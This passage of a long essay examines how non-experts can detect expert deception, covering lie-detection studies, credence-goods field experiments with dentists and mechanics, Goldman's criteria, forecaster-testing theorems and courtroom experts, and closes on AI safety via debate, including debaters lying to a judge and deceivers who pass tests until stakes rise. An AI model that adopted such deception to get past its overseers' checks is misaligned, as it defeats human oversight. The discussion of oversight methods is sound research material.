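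The psychologist Chris Street, one of Levine's critics, accepts that people usually believe what they hear, but thinks they do so as a reasonable guess, not automatically. On his account, which Sánchez and colleagues summarize, people rely on evidence about the particular statement when they have it, and otherwise on what they know about statements in general, most of which are true. Street and colleagues found in an experiment that people relied more on this general knowledge as the clues about individual statements became less informative. A non-expert rarely has good clues about an expert's particular claim, so if Street is right, her verdict on the dentist's diagnosis will mostly reflect what she already thought about dentists.

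*The Source of the Truth Bias*, another set of four experiments, points to a different cause. The last experiment supported the view that people lean towards belief when a statement seems internally consistent. If so, an expert who keeps his story coherent would be believed for that reason, and would also pass checks for consistency.

The most optimistic critics think people detect lies unconsciously. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016), ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney argue that calling someone a liar is socially harmful, so people register signs of deception without becoming aware of them until being deceived would do more harm. In one study they cite, people watched actors lie or tell the truth, then sorted words into categories. They were faster to sort words such as "deception" correctly after a liar's face flashed by too briefly for them to notice. In another, people's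 skin temperature dropped as they watched someone lie. People whose partners had lied to them in a game about dividing money were less interested in dealing with those partners again, even though they didn't know about the lie.

If this is right, a patient's vague reluctance to go back to a dentist might be some evidence that the dentist lied. But ten Brinke and colleagues describe the word-sorting effects as modest, and they cite no study for most of the predictions they list, including that people would detect lies better with a gun pointed at them. The results also don't show how a patient could distinguish a reaction to deception from an ordinary fear of drills.

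### When judges know the setting

People detect lies much better when they have information besides the speaker's behaviour. Sánchez and colleagues report eight experiments by J. Pete Blair and others in which judges who saw only behaviour were right 57 percent of the time, while judges who also had information about the setting were right 75 percent. In an experiment by Bond and others, one group saw only the speakers' behaviour, a second also learned what incentive each speaker had to lie or tell the truth, and a third learned only the incentives.

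| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker's visible behaviour | 51% |
| Behaviour and the speaker's incentives | 76% |
| The speaker's incentives alone | 97% |

The judges who could see the speakers did worse than those who couldn't, evidently because they gave some weight to the speakers' manner.

These results don't carry over easily to a patient and her dentist. Judging honesty by incentives could be 97 percent accurate only if almost everyone with a reason to lie lied and almost everyone else told the truth. But an honest dentist and a dishonest one can earn the same fee for the same crown. Knowing that the dentist profits gives the patient a reason for caution, but it doesn't tell her whether the dentist is honest.

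Information about the setting also helps by letting a judge compare a statement with facts she already has. Levine holds that this comparison is usually more revealing than looking for contradictions within the statement. It is also the one that a capability gap makes harder. The dentist's patient, for example, can't check his account this way because she doesn't know how teeth crack.

She may still know the circumstances of the diagnosis. If the dentist says that he took the X-ray this morning, and she remembers that nobody took one, she has caught a false statement without knowing any dentistry. If he says that her insurer requires the crown before the end of the month, she can ask the insurer. Levine thinks that people who are good at catching lies do it by drawing out information, not by reading faces. So she would do better to ask about dates, documents and other people, which she knows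 as much about as he does, than to study his expression.

### How people find out that someone lied

Hee Sun Park and colleagues took a different approach in 2002. They asked 202 American students to recall a time when they had discovered that someone had lied to them, and to explain how they found out. Eight couldn't think of a lie. Graham gives the main methods that the others reported:

| How the lie came to light | Share |
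|---|---|
| Information from a third party | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
| The liar's confession | 14% |
| The liar's behaviour | 2% |

About 4 percent of the lies came to light within an hour and another 21 percent within a day, while many of the rest took weeks or months. Only three students had caught a lie from the liar's behavior while the liar was telling it.

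Later studies have mostly had similar results. Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero put the same questions to 22 police officers and 22 other people in Spain, and the most common source of clues was again a third party. When asked beforehand how lies can be detected, both groups had mostly named the liar's behaviour. Across four studies, 82 percent of the clues that people reported came from something other than behaviour and 17 percent from behaviour, though at least one other study did not find this difference.

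Park's question didn't cover what people tried without success. The students might have searched their friends' faces for signs of guilt, found nothing, and then remembered only the photograph that exposed the lie. Sánchez and colleagues therefore asked people, over ten weeks, to fill in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie and to list everything they had done. When participants suspected a lie, they looked for both behavioural signs and outside information, but the outside information was more useful. Many lies came to light before anyone was suspicious.

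A more serious gap in this evidence, which a better questionnaire wouldn't fill, is that people can report only the lies they have discovered. If a method of lying always succeeds, its victims have nothing to recall, so the percentages show how people discovered the lies they reported, but not how many lies go undiscovered. Nobody checked whether the reported lies were in fact lies, either. Park and colleagues warned readers not to put much weight on the exact figures, since neither the students nor the lies were a random sample.

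Liars' own reports give some idea of how many lies go unexposed. In 1996 Bella DePaulo and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other adults keep a diary of every lie they told for a week. According to Graham, about 23 percent of the students and 15 percent of the other adults said that a lie had been discovered. The hearers of the remaining lies either believed them or kept their doubts to themselves. Some of these lies were presumably discovered after the week ended.

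An expert's lies probably go undetected more often than these everyday ones. Most of the lies in Park's study came from friends, partners and relatives, whose lives overlap with those of the people they lie to. A friend who says she is ill at home may be seen at the county fair. A dentist, by contrast, may know no one his patient knows, usually keeps the physical evidence, and could lose his licence if he confessed.

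### Services that buyers can't judge afterwards

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge whether she needed it, or how good it was, even after receiving it. A crown on a painless tooth is a credence good, but a restaurant meal isn't, because the customer can find out whether the soup is good by tasting it. Sellers of credence goods can cheat by selling more than the customer needs, doing less than she needs, or charging for something they didn't provide.

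Customers can't report this kind of cheating, so economists have measured it by sending in customers of their own. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues sent passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on significantly longer detours. When a passenger also seemed not to know the local fares, the chance of a manipulated bill rose by about 15 percentage points. Drivers treated passengers who looked rich about the same as those who didn't.

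Dentists have a much larger advantage than the taxi drivers, who only knew the streets and the tariff. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In 28 percent of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists who appeared to have spare capacity did so more often. Seeming better informed didn't significantly help the patient.

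That rate does not measure how often dentists lie, because some of these dentists may have misread the X-ray and others may sincerely believe in treating small defects early. The link with spare capacity suggests that money had some influence, but a dentist with an empty calendar could persuade himself that a doubtful tooth needs work.

Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to a series of garages for *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*. The mechanics recommended repairs that the car didn't need and also missed defects that it had. They did about as badly when they had reason to expect him back as a regular customer. This makes sense if customers can't tell good repairs from bad ones, because a mechanic then has little to lose by cheating a regular. (A reputation can protect customers only if somebody finds out what the expert did, which limits what track records can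 show.)

Economists have tested several remedies in laboratory markets, where students play buyers and sellers for money. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter found that making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem had a large effect, while letting buyers verify which service they had received had little or no effect. Liability stops a seller from doing too little, since the buyer can see that her problem persists. It protects her less against a seller who does too much, because the problem is solved either way.

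A second opinion addresses that kind of cheating more directly. Mimra, Waibel and Alexander Rasch found in another laboratory experiment that sellers sold fewer needless services when buyers could consult a second seller. If two dentists each have a 28 percent chance, the Zurich figure, of recommending treatment for a sound tooth, and they judge independently, both will recommend it about 8 percent of the time. A second opinion helps less if the dentists learned the same habits or are looking at the same misleading X-ray.

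Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the financial motive to lie, because a dentist who won't treat the tooth earns nothing extra by reporting a crack. The patient then doesn't have to judge from the dentist's face whether he is lying. But she pays for an extra visit, and the arrangement fails if the second dentist secretly pays the first for referrals. It also doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

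### What the outcome reveals, and when

Later events will expose some lies. If a mechanic says he has replaced a dead battery and the car still won't start, the owner knows something is wrong, and she can take the car back or refuse to pay. Experts who lie only when they can get away with it will tend to avoid such lies.

Other lies come to light only after they have harmed the person who believed them. A doctor who says that a slowly poisonous drug is safe may not face an accusation until ten years later, when the patient's kidneys have already failed. Exposure may still protect other patients. The prospect of it may also deter the doctor, if he expects to be in practice by then and if someone can trace the damage to the drug.

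Some lies have outcomes that never expose them. Needless treatment is well suited to deception because, when it succeeds, it looks the same as necessary treatment that succeeded. If a dentist competently crowns a healthy tooth, it feels fine afterwards, just as it would if it had been cracked and needed the crown. The patient may even be grateful and recommend him to her friends.

Comparing many patients can bring such a practice under suspicion, as it did with Charmoli's crowns. Field experiments offer another way to detect it. The researchers in Zurich knew the condition of the tooth before the dentist saw it, just as the woman with the two wines knew which one she had poured, so they didn't have to infer from the result of a treatment whether it had been necessary. An insurer or a regulator could test dentists by sending them patients whose teeth other dentists had already examined. A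 patient with an undiagnosed tooth can't run that test herself because she doesn't know the tooth's condition.

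## Credentials, track records and interests

A patient who can't tell from her tooth or her dentist's face whether he is lying can still look into his credentials, track record and interests. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) gives a reason to judge experts this way instead of by their arguments.

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's radical revision of ancient history and thought it was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that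 he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

If false arguments in a field convince a non-expert as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' theorem, finding an argument convincing should not change their mind.

Someone who follows this policy ignores true arguments along with false ones. Alexander accepts this, and says that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. The policy also protects whatever a person's circle already believes, which in some circles includes astrology. If an assistant had explained to one of Charmoli's patients how he was cheating her, a patient with this policy would have disregarded the explanation and kept her appointment. Alexander applies the policy only to subjects he knows little about and in which deceptive arguments are common. But many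 non-experts are in that position with an expert, and they need a way to judge him that doesn't depend on how convincing he is.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considers a non-expert who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead. These kinds of evidence bear differently on competence and honesty, and a deceiver can fake each of them.

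| Evidence | What it suggests about competence | What it suggests about honesty | How a deceiver could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Someone who can answer objections probably knows the subject | Very little | Rehearse answers and invent details |
| Agreement by other experts | Independent experts rarely make the same mistake | Honest experts would contradict a lie | Recruit allies or people who copy him |
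| Appraisals, including credentials | Examiners have tested him | Little, unless someone has examined his conduct | Buy a sham credential, or earn a real one |
| Interests and biases | Little | He has, or lacks, a motive to lie | Hide payments |
| Track record | A lot, if the questions were hard | How he behaves on questions like those | Tell the truth until a lie is worth it |

Goldman asks which of two experts deserves more trust. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero focuses on experts, such as mechanics, lawyers and politicians, whose interests diverge from those of the people they advise. He separates the question of whether someone is an expert from whether they believe what they say.

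Guerrero argues that when an expert's interests diverge from a listener's, the listener doesn't gain knowledge just by taking the expert's word, even if what the expert says is true. The listener could easily have met a dishonest expert and believed him just as readily, he says, so she must investigate an expert before she can know something from him.

### Judging who knows more

Goldman thinks a non-expert can learn something from an argument between experts even if she can't assess their claims. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, she has some reason to think the first knows more. Guerrero replies that a coach can train people to respond confidently to every objection, even those they can't really answer. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless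 the experts are also skilled debaters.

When nobody is trying to fool them, people are fairly good at telling who knows more. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (2024), Bower, Han and colleagues asked 100 people to answer trivia questions on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, and to describe related pictures. Another 160 people guessed which of two participants had scored higher, using only their descriptions. They were right 65 percent of the time when they saw one description from each person, and 74 percent when they saw twelve. Even the participants' own scores on half of the questions could predict who would do better on the other half only 79 percent of the time.

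The judges favoured people who gave specific details. This was sensible, because people who scored above 90 percent gave about three times as many details as people who scored below 50 percent. But judges who knew little about a subject also gave credit for false details. One participant described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park." A judge who doesn't know that Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park* can't hold the mistake against the participant and sees it as an additional fact.

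Only about 14 percent of the specific statements were false, and the participants had no reason to mislead anyone. But a deceiver could invent any number of details, and the people who most needed an expert would be the most impressed. In an earlier experiment that Bower and colleagues cite, people could distinguish doctors' advice from laypeople's, but they took longer words, which anyone can use, as a sign of expertise.

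### When more experts add nothing

If two experts agree, a non-expert should usually be more confident than if she had heard from only one. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when this fails. Suppose experts X and Y both say that a claim is true. Then

odds after both = odds before × (P(X says so if true) ÷ P(X says so if false)) × (P(Y agrees with X if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X if false))

Suppose two experts, X and Y, are each right 80 percent of the time, and a non-expert starts with even odds that a claim is true. After X asserts it, she should be 80 percent confident. If Y worked independently, his agreement multiplies the odds by another 4, and her confidence should rise to 94 percent. But if Y repeats whatever X says, he agrees whether the claim is true or false, so his agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and she should stay at 80 percent. The same holds if Y repeats only 40 percent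 of X's claims, provided he is equally likely to repeat true and false ones, and it holds for any number of such followers.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. He says Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of going by how many experts hold each view. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has also challenged the principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her challenge with a logic exam. Chad copies an answer from Beth. If he first considered whether she was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Similarly, if followers chose their guru carefully, their choice gives an outsider some evidence about the guru.

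Barnett defends a version of the principle that allows for this. He argues that an expert's agreement adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from the other expert's opinion. Chad's answer adds something if he might have decided not to copy Beth.

Barnett's account also covers people who have never copied anyone. In his example, one woman tells a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, while millions tell it from how the chicken struts. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and everyone applies their own method perfectly. If the woman says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely.

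Levy doubts that outsiders can judge how independent experts are of one another. Scientists rely on one another all the time, and they should. A biologist who knows little about evolutionary theory is right to distrust a result that conflicts with it. Critics of climate science call the agreement among climate scientists groupthink, and a non-expert would have to know how the field works to tell whether its members defer to one another too much. But a dental patient can get an independent second opinion by not telling the second dentist what the first one said.

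### Credentials, misconduct and money

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In a 2011 paper, she argued that laypeople can judge scientists well enough using information that is easy to find online. In her hierarchy of experts, as Levy describes it, a doctorate counts for more than a master's degree, active research counts for more than a doctorate, and major grants and awards count for more still.

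Levy objects that in long-running disputes both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of people who spread doubt about established science. Interested parties have also set up their own institutes and prizes. Guerrero adds that non-experts often can't tell a serious credential from a sham one, and that professional bodies are slow to expel their own members.

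Anderson also proposes criteria for honesty and for what she calls epistemic responsibility, and Guerrero gives a related list of warning signs, including faking data, quoting selectively, misrepresenting opponents, avoiding review by other experts, and repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. A non-expert can see that someone who has faked data once is less likely to be trustworthy than someone who hasn't, even without understanding the data. But non-experts can't use the list to identify a deceiver whom nobody has caught. Guerrero also finds the available information about most experts patchy, partly because experts manage their own reputations.

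Goldman's evidence about interests comes from research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The difference gives readers a reason to discount a favourable study that a company paid for, but it doesn't show that anyone lied, since companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

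Learning about experts' interests helps less when they all have the same ones. Guerrero points out that people already know mechanics and dentists profit from the work they recommend. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest is more informative. A dentist who tells a patient that she doesn't need a crown gives up a fee, so greed is unlikely to explain his advice. But a dishonest dentist might turn down a small job to win her trust for a larger one.

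Sometimes the experts' interests can be changed instead. Guerrero recalls the story that officials responsible for preparing a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000 were on a plane when the year began. The airline's passengers didn't have to judge the software or the officials' sincerity.

Guerrero's main proposal is a public database of experts, run by a neutral body. It would list their credentials, successes, failures and misconduct, and mark disputed entries. Courts and journalists could choose experts from it at random, which would stop them from picking someone who says what they want to hear. He concedes that it would work less well in a field where everyone shares the same bias.

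### Should we give up on the problem?

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. He agrees that all five kinds of evidence are relevant, but argues that when a person is unsure whom to trust, she needs expertise to use them properly. He compares her to an epidemiologist who judges the economic costs of a lockdown. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing and regard the trespasser's judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, non-experts are unlikely to do better.

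Levy thinks people use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have. People on both sides of a disagreement accept credentials from institutions they trust, so those who start out trusting the wrong institutions will go further wrong by applying the same criteria. He would rather promote better trust than offer criteria for choosing between experts.

This argument is convincing for public disputes that have lasted for decades, in which one side may have worked hard to make every criterion fail. But Levy also says that if a track record were enough to settle a dispute, people would usually have settled it already. His examples are therefore the disputes in which the criteria have failed, so they don't show how often the criteria work. A patient choosing a dentist is in a different position if she can get figures like the crown counts that cast suspicion on Charmoli.

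### Fifty correct answers

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a non-expert can get. Only an expert can predict today that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that other people don't. Luck is also a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective drug from thousands. Goldman adds that people have some reason to trust the students of experts with good records.

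As Levy notes, new brake pads that work well don't show that the old ones needed replacing. A track record is even less use against a patient deceiver, though it can help rule out one who lies at random. Suppose a client thinks there is a 10 percent chance her adviser is dishonest. She asks him 50 routine questions and later confirms that he answered them all correctly. Assume he never makes honest mistakes. If a dishonest adviser would lie on a random tenth of questions, the probability that he would answer all 50 truthfully is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The client's suspicion should therefore fall from 10 percent to about 0.06 percent.

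Now suppose that a dishonest adviser would lie only when the stakes are high. He answers all 50 routine questions correctly, exactly as an honest adviser does, so the likelihood ratio is 1:

odds of dishonesty = (10 to 90) × (1 ÷ 1) = 10 to 90

Her suspicion stays at 10 percent, and would stay there even after 5,000 routine questions. If she had split that 10 percent equally between the two kinds of liar, her suspicion would fall to about 5 percent, and she would suspect almost only the patient kind.

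Meanwhile, the non-expert has learned that the expert is competent. If the questions had yes-or-no answers, he had less than one chance in a quadrillion of guessing them all correctly. So she may start to rely on him for larger decisions, and a patient deceiver would wait until then to mislead her.

The non-expert's best hope is to test the expert when he thinks the stakes are real. Suppose a deceptive expert would lie on half of all high-stakes questions. If she asks him five whose answers she secretly knows, he has one chance in 32 of passing. If he passes, her suspicion would fall from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. The researchers in Zurich tested dentists in roughly this way. The test works only if the expert can't tell planted questions from real ones, and a wide capability gap may help him tell them apart.

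### Passing a test without knowing anything

The client's 50 questions had definite answers. Many experts give probabilities instead, which makes it surprisingly hard to show even that they are competent.

One natural test of a weather forecaster is calibration. It should rain on about 30 percent of the days when he gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for his other forecasts. In 1998 the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

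He corrects his past errors at random. If it has rained on four more of his "30 percent" days than forecast, and on four fewer of his "40 percent" days, he tosses a coin to decide which of the two forecasts to give tomorrow.

- If it rains, the "30 percent" error grows by 0.7 if he gave that forecast, or the "40 percent" error shrinks by 0.6 if he gave that one.
- If it stays dry, the "30 percent" error shrinks by 0.3, or the "40 percent" error grows by 0.4.

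Either way, the total error grows by only 0.05 days on average, and he can reduce this by using forecasts that are closer together. When the two errors are unequal, he uses a biased coin. The method works as long as the weather doesn't depend on how his coin lands.

A cleverer test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tester announces a rule for passing or failing a forecaster after a fixed number of days, based on his forecasts and the weather. To be fair to experts, the rule must give a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them honestly at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can then pass with a probability as close to 95 percent as he likes, whatever the weather does.

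The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather, which the forecaster wins by passing. It uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which rock-paper-scissors illustrates. A player who knows how often her opponent chooses each move can always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. The theorem implies that she also has a single random strategy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent. In this game, that strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Similarly, a forecaster who knew the probabilities the weather follows could do well by reporting them. The theorem implies that he also has a random strategy that does about as well whatever the probabilities are, so he can use it without knowing them.

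In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests with no fixed end, and to experts who hand over a complete theory at the start. Their theorem applies when the tester judges a theory at each point only by the data so far and the theory's predictions up to the next day. They later constructed a test that doesn't meet this condition, which an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass.

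These theorems don't undermine Goldman's eclipse example, which relies on a test that requires definite, correct predictions. Such a test isn't fair to experts in the tester's sense, because an expert who honestly reports a 50 percent chance can't pass it. A non-expert can insist on definite predictions in astronomy, but if she does so in medicine, she will reject honest doctors who admit they are uncertain.

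### Comparing forecasters and limiting their computation

An ignorant forecaster has a harder time if the tester can compare him with someone who knows the true probabilities. Suppose it rains on half of all days. An expert knows each morning whether the chance of rain is 90 percent or 10 percent, while an ignorant forecaster always gives 50 percent. Both are calibrated. To compare them, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened. Over 20 days on which the likelier weather occurs 18 times, she gets

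- expert: 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0015
- ignorant forecaster: 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The expert's forecasts fit the weather about 1,600 times better. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that such a comparison can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, unless the other's forecasts are close to those probabilities. In the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is still calibrated when the tester groups the days by what the other forecasters said. The ignorant forecaster would fail this test, because it rains on 90 percent of the days when he says 50 percent and the expert says 90.

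A tester who compares two ignorant forecasters learns only whose forecasts fit the outcomes better. She also has to wait for those outcomes. Peer prediction tries to avoid the wait by scoring experts against one another's reports.

A forecaster without knowledge can also fail a test if his computing power is limited. Sandroni proved that a strategy for passing exists, but the forecaster may not be able to compute it in time. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this in 2009 to design a test that is quick to run but computationally hard to pass without knowledge.

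Suppose, for example, that the forecaster has to predict a string of digits one at a time. The first part spells out a huge number that is the product of two primes, and the next part may or may not spell out those primes, smaller one first. The tester fails him only if the primes appear and he had given them less than a 1 percent chance. Someone who knows the true probabilities fails less than 1 percent of the time, because he gives the primes such a low chance only when they are that unlikely. But an ignorant forecaster who could reliably pass would have to give the right primes at least a 1 percent chance for almost any huge number. He could then find the primes by repeatedly drawing digits at random from his own forecasts and multiplying the results to check them. Nobody knows a fast way to find the primes of such huge numbers on an ordinary computer.

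These methods catch forecasters who don't know the true probabilities. A lying expert does know them, so he can report them honestly throughout the test and lie afterwards about the one forecast that matters to him. Suppose he tells a patient that a drug has a 2 percent chance of harming her, while an honest doctor correctly tells her 20 percent. If the drug harms her, the outcome favours the honest doctor by 10 to 1. But there is an 80 percent chance that it won't, and then the outcome slightly favours the liar, by 98 to 80.

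## Setting experts against each other

Suppose one doctor tells a patient that a drug has a 2 percent chance of harming her, and another says 20 percent. She can't work out the risk herself, but she can ask each doctor what is wrong with the other's figure. If the second doctor replies that the first counted only patients who finished the course, and that many others stopped because the drug made them ill, she may immediately see why that matters, even though she wouldn't have thought of it herself.

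A non-expert who sets experts against each other is relying on the idea that people who can't find a flaw can often recognise it once a rival expert points to it. For example, a chess beginner could see the flaw in her adviser's move once someone showed her the rook check that refuted it. This works only if the experts aren't colluding and at least one of them wants the truth to win and can show the flaw in steps the non-expert can follow.

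The expert who points out the flaw doesn't need to be honest. A rival who would lie for a fee will still expose a real flaw if doing so wins him the patient. Even a completely honest rival may be no use to the patient. A dentist who has seen thousands of X-rays may be sure that a line isn't a crack but have nothing to show her except his own certainty.

### What a rival has reason to reveal

Rivals are most obviously useful against experts who deceive by leaving things out. Suppose a company has run ten equally good trials of a drug, and four found that the drug worked while six found that it didn't. The company can hide trials but can't forge them. It shows a patient only the four successes, and she concludes that all the evidence favors the drug, although the company told her nothing false.

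*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between people who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the person deciding is sophisticated and well informed. For example, a patient who knows that a company ran ten trials of a drug it wants to sell can assume that any trial it doesn't show her failed. A company with nine successes then does best to show all nine, because if it showed eight, she would assume that two had failed. The same reasoning applies to any number of successes, so she learns the truth from the company alone.

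Most patients don't know how many trials a company has run, so they can't draw this inference. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition generally isn't enough to protect unsophisticated or poorly informed people, but it can be if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. A competitor that loses money whenever this drug sells will show the patient the six failures. She can then weigh the four successes against them, even if she hadn't known about the failures before.

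Competitors don't always have opposed interests, though. If the second company sells a drug that works in the same way, publicizing the six failures would hurt its own sales, so it may keep quiet about them. Similarly, a dentist who sells crowns and a dentist who sells fillings could, without conspiring, argue about which of the two a tooth needs and never mention that it needs neither.

A rival also has to know what the other expert is hiding and be able to show evidence of it. A second dentist who examined one of Charmoli's patients after the drilling would have seen only a broken tooth. If a rival says only that he has heard about six failed trials, the patient has one expert's word against another's. Even if he can show her the trials, the company may reply that its four successful ones were larger and better run, and then she needs to know something about how to judge a trial.

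### Opposing experts in court

Courts in Britain and the United States rely on rivalry between experts. Each side presents the best evidence for its case and attacks the other side's, and jurors who may know nothing about the science have to decide. Goldman compares a non-expert who hears two experts disagree to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is. It is harder to check an expert this way when the expert's conclusion depends on reasoning the juror can't follow.

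To test whether jurors notice bad science, psychologists have had people read about invented trials. In an experiment that Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez published in 2009, an expert witness described research he had done on memory and suggestibility. Some people read about a sound study, while others read about one that had no control group, one that had a confound (an extra difference between the groups that could explain the result), or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have affected the outcome. People rated the study without a control group lower than the sound one, but they didn't mark down either of the other flawed studies.

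An opposing expert might help jurors tell sound science from unsound, or he might only make them more sceptical of both. For example, jurors who would have accepted 80 percent of expert testimony might accept only 40 percent, whether or not the science is sound.

Lora Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that opposing experts made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no more sensitive to its flaws. However, Jacqueline Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that cross-examination could teach mock jurors to notice a missing control group. People in the 2009 experiment had noticed that same flaw without help, so it may be unusually easy to explain.

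*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) lists some of lawyers' other complaints about adversarial trials. The more skilful advocate may win whatever the facts are. American prosecutors usually have more money and better access to forensic laboratories than the defence. Lawyers can also keep evidence secret until the trial so that their opponents have no time to answer it.

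### How a debate narrows a disagreement

Michael and colleagues were interested in trials because AI researchers hope to use something similar to check AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called debate. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. If the same AI model argues both sides, neither side has the advantage that a better lawyer gives in a trial. Each system is trained to win, and one can win only if the other loses, so neither has a reason to help the other deceive the judge.

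Both debaters in this game may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope both will learn to tell the truth, but that hope depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say experiments have to determine where that is true.

They illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater called Alice says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge doesn't want to test every number, so she asks Alice how many of the seven are in each half of the range. Alice's total is wrong, so if her two counts add up to seven, at least one must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half she has miscounted, Alice divides that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left.

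| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 15 by 3. The judge has only had to do some addition and test one number. If the range had gone up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than a million trillion trillion, the debaters would have needed only 100 rounds of halving, and the judge would still have had to test only one number.

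But the judge depends on Bob at every step. If Bob had disputed Alice's count for 0 to 7, which was correct, Alice would have won with a false total. Bob might do this if he were secretly on her side or didn't know which half was wrong.

Debates about ordinary questions can narrow in the same way. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear about beaches, prices or the weather, because each debater is supposed to pick the strongest objection to what the other has just said. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses for abandoning her first answer.

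### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which is the standard of speed that defines P and NP. On its own, H can answer the questions in P. If a debater gives it a statement x to check, it can also confirm a "yes" to any question in NP. If an opponent can then reply with a statement y, the answer is "yes" when

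there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts x and y

In other words, Alice can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues point out that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal debate can decide every question in PSPACE. In Hex, for example, two perfect players can play out a given position to show a beginner which side wins, and the beginner only has to know the rules.

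Interactive proofs use only one expert and can settle the same questions as debate, so in theory a second expert adds nothing. But people can also debate claims that nobody has stated mathematically.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list many ways real debates might fall short. People may believe whatever they want to hear. They may also have trouble judging a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, because even if the debate ends with a single inference, they might not know what any of the terms in that inference mean. Irving and colleagues think a judge could often check such an inference by its form alone, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about this. Some conclusions also depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together, while a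 debate examines only one line of argument.

The judge in their first experiment was a simple computer program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge chose the honest debater's digit for 88.9 percent of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever wrong digit worked best. The liar had to name that digit before the debate began. When he could change his answer during the debate, the figure fell to 74.4 percent.

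### Judges who hadn't read the story

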